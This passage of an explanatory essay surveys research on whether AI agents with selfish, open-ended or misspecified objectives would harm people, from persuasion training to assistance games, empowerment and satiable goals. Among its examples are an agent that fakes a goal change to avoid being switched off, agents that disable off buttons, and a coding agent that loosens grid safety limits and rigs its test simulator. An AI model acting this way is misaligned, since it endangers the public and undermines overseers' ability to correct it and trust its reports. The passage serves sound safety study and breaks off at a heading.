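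### Training on sales, votes and attention

El and Zou gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, an objective through training instead of instructions. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who each chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

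The models had instructions to stay truthful. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged which texts contained falsehoods.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Texts with falsehoods, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
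| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The abstract's figure of 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, a large rise from a low base. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain, deception rose by 5.7 per cent.

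Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate while winning more often. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain, which suggests that some of the change came from the training process rather than from any advantage in lying.

The models trained for approval may simply have learned a style that audiences like, without coming to want sales or votes. They keep none of the proceeds, and the self-centred objective in this case belongs to the company that sells the product. El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained version, and participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). Most of that advantage probably came from honest persuasion, since only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches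 misrepresented the product. But a company that kept the untrained model would be chosen only about 44 times in 100, so competition gives it a reason to accept the training along with the extra falsehoods.

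## Whether the result holds for every objective

Agents that maximise reward, knowledge, control, survival or wealth can all have reasons to harm people, though some of those reasons are much stronger than others. The argument's conclusion is broader, because it covers "whatever objective" the agent is given. This could mean every possible objective, almost every one, or only those that people are likely to choose.

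A list of bad examples can't prove any of these claims. One harmless objective is enough to refute the claim about every possible objective, and harmless objectives are easy to invent. For example, a safe but useless agent might score 1 if the first message it sends is blank and 0 if it isn't. It sends a blank message, and nothing it does afterwards can change its score.

The claim that almost every objective makes the agent harmful needs a way of counting objectives, because there are infinitely many harmful ones and infinitely many harmless ones. Critics of the theorems on power have questioned whether we can learn much from such counts about the agents people build.

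Examples are better evidence about the objectives people are likely to choose, because they can serve as a sample of them. But if one in ten of those objectives were harmless, eleven chosen at random would still all be harmful 31 per cent of the time. Writers also don't choose their examples at random, since someone who wants to warn people will pick objectives that go wrong.

### Moral theories and physical quantities

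In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked what would happen if a very powerful machine acted on a moral theory. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, collect a set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe. They call it a Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which follows orders literally. The genie can reshape reality in unexpected ways, and it lacks the common sense to see what people meant. They expect a sufficiently powerful machine to be similar.

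| What the machine has to do | What it might do instead of what people meant |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience it can have |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground |
| Follow fixed rules | Delete the rules, or build new machines without them |
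| Learn ethics from examples | Learn the wrong principle from a coincidence in the examples |

A machine that has to satisfy people's desires might change those desires, because people want inconsistent things and their wishes often conflict with other people's. It could remove the conflicts by making everybody want only to lie on the ground. Rules in the machine's goal work little better, because "do not harm humans" needs an exact definition of harm. If harm means pain in the nervous system, the machine could prevent it by tampering with people's brains.

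These objectives all concern other people, so none is self-centred. They go wrong because they misdescribe what is good for those people. If Muehlhauser and Helm are right, giving weight to others isn't enough to make an objective safe.

Their evidence consists of stories and the reader's reaction to them, and they admit that they can't show that every moral theory would turn out badly. They don't test virtue theories or Kantian duties, for instance. They recommend one family of theories, in which the machine would aim for what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* is even more optimistic. It notes that much of the research has produced only negative results, but argues that having to state a moral theory precisely enough for a machine can help people choose one.

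In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark looks for a final goal that is both definable and desirable. He warns that a goal can lose its meaning as a machine learns more. For example, the goal of maximising the number of souls in heaven would become meaningless if the machine discovered that there are no souls. Goals that refer only to physical quantities avoid this problem. His candidates are the share of all matter that belongs to one kind of organism, causal entropy, the machine's ability to predict the future, the universe's capacity for computation, and the amount of consciousness in the universe.

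He finds none of them desirable. More consciousness, for example, could mean 10 billion people in unbearable pain instead of 9 billion happy ones. He concludes that a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could better achieve it by eliminating us, because we are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics.

One of Tegmark's candidate objectives is an exception. A machine that maximised the share of matter in human bodies would need people, though it might keep them confined like battery hens.

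### Complicated values and fragile values

Yudkowsky offers a more general reason why grand objectives fail. He thinks human values are complicated and a machine needs most of the detail. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he describes people who hope instead to find one very simple utility function that is all a superintelligence needs.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates the idea with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. It argues that nobody could write that list as one page of computer code, because most of the items would need long definitions. It concedes that nobody can prove this without first settling what values are. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest program that specifies them would be long. A random machine is therefore very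 unlikely to maximise them.

Complexity is different from fragility. A phone number is simple but fragile, because one wrong digit connects you to a stranger. A stew recipe may be long, but leaving out the bay leaf won't ruin the stew. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are complex and fragile. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's example of a future that lacks only the human capacity for boredom, in which minds replay a single excellent experience forever.

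Carlsmith mentions the researcher Katja Grace's reply that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of small change. Leaving out boredom, for instance, removes a whole component of what people value, while a typical small error might do much less damage.

The best formal case for fragility that Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart". Two scoring rules can rank ordinary options alike but extreme ones differently. If a cook scores soup only by its saltiness, adding a pinch of salt improves it, but the highest-scoring soup is inedible. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond the ordinary options, so it finds options that the rules rank differently. Carlsmith doesn't regard this as proof that a utility function must be exactly right.

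A future can also fall short of the best one without being terrible. *No Easy Eutopia*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines how close to ideal a future must be to capture most of the possible value. If very few futures come close enough, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the ideal future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. The paper describes this implication as counterintuitive but still rejects the view that a near-ideal future is easy to reach.

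### A bound on what designers have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, formalises the complexity of value as a theorem. The theorem covers objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. For example, designers could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves. The theorem does not cover objectives that score the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. It also does not cover the agent that only has to send a blank message.

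In the model, a true reward *r*\* scores each outcome between −1 and 1 according to how much the designers want it. The designers give the agent a proxy reward, *r̂*. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

The mutual information I(*r*\*; *r̂*) measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward, and it can't exceed the length of the message from which the agent builds the proxy. For example, if designers answer a million yes-or-no questions about their preferences, the proxy carries at most a million bits of information about the true reward.

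To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what people want:

- The **contemporary value**, *V*₀, is the best expected true reward from a plan chosen without any knowledge of the world or of *r*\*. A robot with an untrained, random network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The **primordial value**, *V̄*, is the best expected true reward from an agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises something unrelated to *r*\*. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula.

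They expect *V*₀ to be well above zero and *V̄* to be close to it. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold *V*†, which can be anywhere from *V̄* + σ̄/2 to *V*₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the second agent obtains. With the threshold at *V*₀, catastrophe covers any agent that leaves people worse off than a useless one would, so it needn't mean extinction.

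Theorem 1 states that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if

I(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + σ̄/2)

where KL(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)). To find *p*, take each outcome and ask how likely a capable agent is to succeed if it tries to bring about exactly that outcome, averaged over all the ways the world might be. The highest of these chances is *p*.

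A simple case shows why *p* matters so much. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The agent will be able to reach one outcome in 100, but the designers don't know which. Picking out one safe outcome takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). If the designers pick out only one, the agent will be unable to reach it 99 times in 100, and will then almost certainly end up with an unsafe outcome. If they list 100 safe outcomes, using about 1,000 bits, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. The proof shows that no proxy can do as well with fewer than about 540 bits.

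Marklund and colleagues also give a more realistic example, in which an electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. The proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but they couldn't list every possible trick in advance.

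The table shows how much information the theorem requires when *V*† is 0.5.

| *V̄* + σ̄/2 | *p* | Least information in a safe proxy |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 bits, or about a kilobyte |
| One millionth | 1 in a billion | 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte |
| So small that picking out one safe outcome takes a terabyte | 1 in a million | About half a million terabytes |

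Marklund and colleagues' claim that no practical proxy is safe depends on rough guesses about how much data a safe one would need. They suppose that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers would have to list millions or billions of outcomes. A company could easily supply a gigabyte, which is roughly the text of a thousand long novels, but half a million terabytes would be far more than it could supply.

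### The conditions behind the theorem

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so designers who specify that a world with 1,000 trees is good must separately specify that a world with 1,001 trees is good. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equally good ones, so *p* becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely changes the bound, because if one outcome is out of reach, very similar ones probably are too.

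Their reply is convincing for small groups of nearly identical outcomes. But suppose a group contains every future in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. A very capable agent could almost certainly reach one of those futures, so *p* would be close to 1 and the 9 billion bits in the table would shrink to 9. The designers would then mainly need to define "nobody gets hurt".

The theorem also depends on how the agent chooses between plans that tie for the highest proxy reward. In the model, it goes down a fixed list of possible results that has nothing to do with what people want. If it broke ties by doing nothing, it could achieve about the contemporary value even with a proxy that gives every outcome the same score and so carries no information, and the theorem would be false. This weakens the result for satiable objectives, which can leave a great many plans tied for best.

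### When less capability is better

Marklund and colleagues call their theorem about limited agents Goldilocks' Law. In this part of the model, the agent starts with the plans that look best to someone who knows nothing about the world, and is penalised for departing from an even mix of them. A number λ sets how hard it pursues the proxy. As long as some of these plans might turn out better than others, for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a setting of λ that do better than the contemporary value.

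Suppose two plans look equally good, but one will turn out to be worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. Choosing each half the time gives an average of 0.5. A proxy that favours the better plan 60 per cent of the time provides only about 0.03 bits of information about which plan is better. An agent that chooses the favoured plan more often, but not always, can still raise the average to about 0.51. The gain is small, but the agent is safe because it considers only the original plans. In practice, developers impose similar limits by keeping a model close to an earlier version or by stopping its training early.

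### What "maximise my knowledge" leaves out

Marklund and colleagues don't discuss self-centred objectives, so the following is an inference from their model. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise its own knowledge, and would have chosen the same formula for information gain no matter what people wanted. The formula then carries no information about *r*\*. With any such objective, the agent's expected true reward is at most the primordial value, *V̄*, which is below every threshold for catastrophe.

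Designers might choose knowledge as the objective because people tend to value it, but picking it from 1,024 candidates would convey at most 10 bits of information about what people want. Picking paperclips or a bank balance would convey about as little. This supports the claim that an impressive-sounding objective is no safer than making paperclips. It gives no particular reason to fear selfishness, because an impersonal objective can convey just as little about what people want.

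The inference also assumes that *V̄* is close to zero. Musk hoped that a world in which an AI could learn a lot would also be a good world for people. The model rules this out by assuming that nothing about an outcome, including how much the agent learns from it, makes a high true reward more likely. Someone who shares Musk's hope can therefore accept the mathematics and still reject the model.

### Would a smarter machine have better goals?

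Özkural disputes the idea that intelligence can serve any goal. He argues that greater intelligence helps an agent understand the world, including ethics, and form better goals. He also thinks a machine acts intelligently only if it has intelligent goals, which designers can give it.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines several versions of this objection. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, as people can, and would see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Dung gives the usual reply that this ability doesn't supply a motive, since a machine could write excellent papers on ethics and still aim only to make paperclips.

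Another version relies on three philosophical claims: there are objective moral truths, we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then know what is right and want to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

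Dung answers that the link is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine writes "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Philosophers who accept the link would say the machine never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, but that doesn't make it any less dangerous.

Peter Railton's objection is harder to answer. He suggests that an agent learns to respond to evidence and to ethical considerations together, and supports this partly with research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. His view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that bad goals are possible, because he doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral. But if he is right, the machines people actually build might be less likely to have such goals.

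In response, Dung points to reinforcement learning, where systems become extremely good at maximising almost any reward, including meaningless ones. Some earn points in a video game by circling endlessly. This shows that skill at one game doesn't require a sensible goal. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of the wide range of skills a superintelligence would need. He also suggests that the reward function determines the system's final goal, which Turner disputes.

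Intelligence might weaken a machine's commitment to its assigned goal without giving it a better one. Tegmark notes that people use contraceptives even though they know evolution selected them for passing on their genes. A clever machine might similarly find its assigned goal banal and look for a way round it, but it could do this as easily with a friendly goal as with a harmful one.

Other agents could also give it a reason to change its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip maximiser whose programmers may switch it off. Suppose that with its present goal it would make 1,000 paperclips if it survived, but has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, so it can expect to make 100. If it gives the programmers' wishes equal weight, they leave it on and it makes 500, so by its original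 goal it should change. This works only if the programmers can see at least part of its real goal, because otherwise it does better by pretending to have changed.

Miller and colleagues expect an agent with a few powerful rivals to make some changes of this kind. An agent in fierce competition with many equal rivals might abandon almost all of its original goal for whatever helps it survive. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no such reason to change, so the orthogonality thesis is most secure in the case that the argument's fifth premise describes.

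### A chain of unlikely steps

Özkural objects that the route to extinction depends on a long chain of weak assumptions whose combined probability must be very low. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's summary of the argument, which makes four claims: a random mind would probably be unfriendly; human values are so fragile that roughly human values could soon go wrong; a machine could improve itself too quickly for people to stop it; and unless its design was provably friendly from the start, it would then probably not respect people's right to exist.

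If each of the four claims had a probability of 50 per cent and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 66 per cent. Özkural rightly complains that nobody has evidence for the high probabilities, but he has no measurements to support low ones either. The claims aren't independent, because a machine that improves itself very quickly also leaves people less time to correct its values. There may also be several routes to the same outcome. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 6 per cent chance, the chance that at least one led there would be 46 per cent.

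Some steps in the argument have become stronger since he wrote. As he said, an AI doesn't have to be an autonomous agent, but companies now build agents on purpose, including the models that spend a simulated year running a vending machine. Other steps aren't always necessary. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes a very capable agent, however quickly it became capable.

Like Thorstad's criticisms, this objection weakens forecasts of extinction more than it weakens the conditional claim about an agent that meets all five premises.

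### Agents without a fixed goal

People rarely seem to maximise one thing. Someone may want company on Friday and quiet on Sunday. Language models can be even less consistent. GPT-4o, for example, attacked far less often after researchers told it that it was playing a game. If future systems also pursue different goals in different situations, a prediction that assumes one fixed goal could be badly wrong.

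Giving an agent several goals doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because the agent can combine them, such as making paperclips and making staples, into a single score and maximise that. An objection to this reasoning is that the score may change with the situation.

A traditional reply is that agents with inconsistent preferences end up worse off. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has its original drink and is three pence poorer. A highly competent agent would presumably avoid this, but it could do so without becoming a maximiser, for example by refusing to buy back a drink it had given up.

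Carlsmith quotes Soares, one of the people who fear AI most, who predicts that the first artificial minds will be messy, with no clearly separate goal, and that their later behaviour will depend on how they resolve their inner tensions. Yudkowsky adds that wrong predictions expose false beliefs, but nothing in the world corrects a bad choice of goal. A messy mind that reflected on itself might therefore settle on almost any consistent set of goals. This is a further step in the argument and needs its own evidence.

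Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. But they leave to future work the question of whether systems that stop learning before release behave as if they were optimising such an objective.

Changeable motives protect people mainly from long plans. Suppose a model plans to disable a power grid over 30 days, and each day there is a 10 per cent chance that its motives change and it drops the plan. It would finish about 4 per cent of the time. Changeable motives protect people less from a harmful act that takes a minute, because a model that carries out a million tasks a day could do serious damage even if it had a harmful motive during only one of them.

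### Does the argument condemn other people too?

Carlsmith worries that the case for fragile values proves too much, because if a small difference in values is disastrous under extreme optimisation, other people's values are dangerous too. Some of his friends would accept a future of endless repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would have almost no value. People who want to maximise happiness and people who want to minimise suffering often agree about everyday cases, but at the extreme the first group wants a universe full of bliss and the second wants an empty one. A sufficiently suspicious person could end up trusting only his present self.

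Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with absolute power than a paperclip maximiser would. One possible explanation is that people would come to agree if they reflected long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines a similar hypothesis, that most powerful people would come to understand what makes the future good and care enough to pursue it. If so, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of going well.

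The theorem about information suggests another difference. People have similar bodies and brains and share much of their culture, so we can infer a great deal about one person's values from another's, but almost nothing from a formula for information gain. A neighbour is therefore a much better proxy than a knowledge maximiser, though perhaps not one good enough to trust with absolute power.

Selfish people are a closer comparison for self-centred machines. Two people who each want things for themselves can live on the same street for decades. Carlsmith thinks this has less to do with shared values than with the balance of power, since neither can take over the world. But he doubts that a balance among machines would protect people. If one machine aims to make staples, another aims to make drawing pins and neither values people, they may make a deal that leaves people out. Those who do care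 about people would need some power of their own.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay argues that powerful newcomers with different values don't always make us worse off. If they did, population growth would be bad for each of us, because it adds people who don't share our values and reduces our share of power. Yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. Newcomers bring work, trade and inventions, and these benefits can outweigh the loss of relative power as long as none of the newcomers can take everything. The reader allows that AI systems could be different if they were warlike or united against people.

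## What changes when the design is less self-centred

Engineers have some control over what goal a machine has, how much of that goal it pursues and what it may do to achieve it. Each of these choices can remove or weaken one of the argument's five premises. The table combines two of these choices, using a town's energy supply as the example.

| | Open-ended | Satiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-centred** | Hold as much electricity as possible. The agent takes everything it can. | Hold 20 units of electricity. The agent takes 20 units even if a hospital needs them, and perhaps more to be safe. |
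| **Other-regarding** | Make everyone as comfortable as possible. The agent never stops managing people's lives, and any mistake about what makes them comfortable does more damage the harder it tries. | Keep every home at 19 degrees. The agent stops once the homes are warm, but it may have taken the fuel from a school. |

The agent keeps taking more because its goal is open-ended, and it is indifferent to the hospital because it gives others no weight. An agent that cares about people can still cause the harms in the bottom row if its objective misdescribes what is good for them or leaves something out.

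### Selfless versions of selfish goals

Özkural suggests turning selfish objectives into selfless ones, and thinks the selfless version is almost always better. The survival agent would try to keep everyone alive. The capital maximiser would make everyone richer, or even out their shares. This change removes premise 2, and also premise 3 if people are among those whose welfare counts. The machine would lose little usefulness, since most designers want it to serve somebody other than itself.

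The agent's behaviour still depends on the exact wording of its new goal. Suppose three people have £10, £20 and £30, and the agent's goal is for them to have equal wealth. It could give each person £20, or it could destroy £30 and leave each with £10. An agent whose goal is for everyone to live as long as possible might lock them all indoors.

Özkural sees this problem in his own goal of maximising the number of free minds, because the agent could fill the universe with tiny identical ones. If a human-like mind runs on 20 watts and the smallest possible mind on a thousandth of a watt, the power for one human-like mind would support 20,000 of the smallest. He proposes extra conditions, such as variety, a minimum standard of conscious thought or a willingness to follow democratic principles. Each condition closes a loophole but must itself be defined, and a strict standard of thought might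 exclude babies.

Even his favourite objective, preserving and spreading life and culture, could lead the agent to harm people. If they threatened the Earth's biosphere, he writes, the agent would intervene and "perhaps decimate humans to heal the earth". The objective gives weight to the human species but not to individual people, so an agent that counts species would do no worse by its objective if it killed nine people in ten, because the species would survive.

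### Learning what people value

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can't adequately describe their values in any set of rules, so a machine should learn those values statistically. A machine could still satisfy people's desires by rewiring them to want only to lie on the ground. To address this, Hibbard's agent judges an outcome at one time from the point of view of people at another time. If people today would rate a future of rewired people at 1 out of 10, it scores 1, even though those people themselves would rate it at 10.

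The method removes premise 3 without requiring anyone to write out a moral theory. But a machine can learn everybody's values only by observing everybody closely, and Hibbard calls his own design "collectivist and intrusive". He says the design goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts, but he prefers it because a libertarian approach would make powerful AI systems compete with one another, which he thinks may be dangerous for people.

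### Asking before acting

In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent's only aim is for a person to get what she wants. It starts out unsure what that is and learns from how she behaves. While it is still learning, it has a reason to let her overrule it.

Suppose the agent could clear some old boxes out of a woman's attic. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 10 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that they contain her letters, in which case clearing them is worth −20. If it clears them without asking, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it leaves them alone, the value is 0. If it asks first, and she agrees only when the boxes are rubbish, the expected value is 7, so it asks. Likewise, it would leave its off switch working, because she would use the switch only when the agent was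 about to do something she didn't want.

With this design, premise 3 no longer applies to the person the agent serves. The design also removes one source of conflict in premise 4, because the agent learns something useful from her attempts to stop it.

The effect weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 46 per cent. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that the boxes are rubbish, it asks only if she makes mistakes less than 2 per cent of the time, and otherwise clears the attic without asking.

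*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) points out that assistance games also assume that the person has a true utility function and that the agent can identify it. If she wants the boxes gone on Monday but misses them on Tuesday, she may have no settled preference for the agent to identify. The agent is also less useful because she has to spend time answering its questions.

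### Giving people more choices

An agent could avoid guessing what people want by increasing what they are able to get. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani explored this idea in 2017, using empowerment, the measure of control in bits, but applying it to the human user instead of the machine. Heitzig and Potham replace that measure with one based on goals. For each goal a person might have, they estimate *C*, the discounted probability that she would achieve it if she tried. Her power is

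*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Squaring *C* rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different prizes, has a chance of 1/2 at each prize, which gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

The measure allows for human error, so the agent has a reason to double-check. Suppose someone presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step by 1 per cent. If the agent obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she intended is 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm, the chance rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower the chance slightly, because she might also make a mistake while confirming. For a similar reason, the agent avoids giving people too many options.

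In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the same two researchers trained a simulated robot on a small grid, where a locked door stood between a person and her destination. Although the robot didn't know where she wanted to go, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way in all five training runs. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and one obstacle.

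When several people are involved, the agent has to decide whose choices matter most. In the 2025 version, it adds up 2^(−*I*) over everyone and tries to keep the total low. A person with no choice at all adds 1, a person with two options adds 1/2, and a person with a million options adds almost nothing. If Anna and Ben have two options each, the total is 1. Taking away Anna's choice raises the total above 1, no matter how many options Ben gets.

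This protection fails when a third person joins them. With two options each, the total is 1.5. If the agent removes Anna's choice and gives the other two eight options each, the total is 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the agent counts this as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham's later paper gives a general rule for preventing such trades. It replaces 2^(−*I*) with 2^(−*ξI*), where *ξ* (xi) has to grow with the population. In a town of 1,000 people, *ξ* would need to be about 10. The agent would then mostly help whoever had the fewest choices, and people who already had several options might get very little help.

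Premises 2 and 3 are false of this agent, yet it still protects itself. In Heitzig and Potham's model, it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good. It leaves a pause button working unless it expects people to press it too often or to lose too much while the agent is paused. A machine that overrated its own usefulness might therefore disable the button that people needed most. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the agent might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve their goals. They ask for independent researchers to test the whole approach for weaknesses.

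### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent that cares about one person can be as indifferent to everybody else as a paperclip maximiser. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, and an assistant learned to help only the user. One version of the assistant maximised the user's empowerment over the next three steps. Another inferred the goal from the user's movements, much as an agent would in an assistance game.

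Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if the assistant leaves the bystander with less control than an assistant acting at random would. The table shows how often this happened in the 100 layouts they generated for each row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
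| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant whose side effects were good as often as bad would score about 50 per cent. Most of these figures are therefore weak evidence that helping one agent tends to harm another, but the 96 per cent figure is much stronger evidence. In the layout Yang and colleagues examined, the assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. They suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant could also freeze the bystander, but disempowered it in only 27 per cent of layouts, possibly because it already expected the bystander to move at random.

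Some of the harm was less direct. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both agents' empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. Removing premise 3 for everyone therefore made the assistant less helpful to the user, who in real life would be the customer and might prefer the assistant that ignored bystanders.

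### An agent that wants only 20 units

Making the objective satiable removes premise 1, and it makes a slight concern for others protect them far better. Suppose an agent is dividing 100 units of electricity between itself and everyone else, as before, but 20 units are enough for it. Its utility is min(*x*, 20), where *x* is the number of units it keeps. If it cares only about itself, it is equally satisfied with 20 units or 100, so it has no reason to leave the other 80. But if it gives other people a weight of even one-millionth, it keeps only 20. The open-ended agent with linear utility took everything unless that weight was at least 0.5.

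A satisfied agent also has less reason to fight. If people offered it a secure 60 units, it would always accept, because winning all 100 wouldn't make it any better off.

A problem arises when the 20 units aren't secure. Suppose the electricity is stored in five batteries of 20 units each, and each battery has a 10 per cent chance of failing.

| Batteries the agent takes | Chance that at least one works | Units left for others |
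|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80 |
| 2 | 99% | 60 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 40 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 20 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0 |

An agent that gives others no weight takes all five batteries, for the same reason that Bostrom's machine keeps checking its 32 paperclips. With a weight of 0.02 on others, it takes two, and with a weight of 0.1, it takes one. This assumes that a unit is worth as much to other people as it is to the agent while the agent has fewer than 20. The agent could also protect its batteries by controlling anyone who might unplug them.

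A machine with a satiable goal may stop when more work would still help. If 1,000 doses of a vaccine satisfy its goal, it has no reason to make another, even if thousands of people are still waiting.

### Neither too little nor too much

The agent takes spare batteries because a surplus does it no harm. The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas has studied goals based on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. For such a goal, too much is as bad as too little. If the agent loses (*x* − 20)² points for having *x* working units, it expects to lose 40 points with one battery, because it has a 10 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. With two batteries, it expects to lose 328 points, mostly because both will probably work and leave it with 40 units, so it takes only one.

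Several such goals can also balance one another. Suppose an agent wants 20 units each of food and water, and is short of food by 10 and water by 2. One more unit of food reduces its penalty by 19 points, and one more unit of water by only 3, so it looks for food first. An agent that maximised the total of food and water would collect whichever was easier to get and might run out of the other. Özkural similarly recommends giving a machine several compatible goals that balance its behaviour, as an animal's instincts do.

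An agent with a homeostatic goal can still be a maximiser. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) defines a reward that is positive when an agent moves closer to its target and negative when it moves away. The paper proves that maximising this reward is equivalent to pursuing stability. The agent no longer seeks unlimited amounts of anything, but it still has a reason to control whatever might disturb the balance, such as people opening the windows of a room it keeps at a set temperature.

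It is also uncertain whether language models can stick to such goals. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave models simplified tasks based on biology and economics, and report that the models systematically behaved like runaway optimisers. In *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta wanted to know whether this old worry about reinforcement learning still applied to language models, and found it strange that it clearly did.

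*Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for further research, describes the models as collapsing from several goals, or limited ones, into maximising one thing without limit. It aims to find out when, why and how this happens. The tests suggest that designers can't remove premise 1 just by describing a limited goal to a model. They are weaker evidence that the model wants more of anything, because it might have fallen into repeating the same action.

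### Stopping short of the best plan

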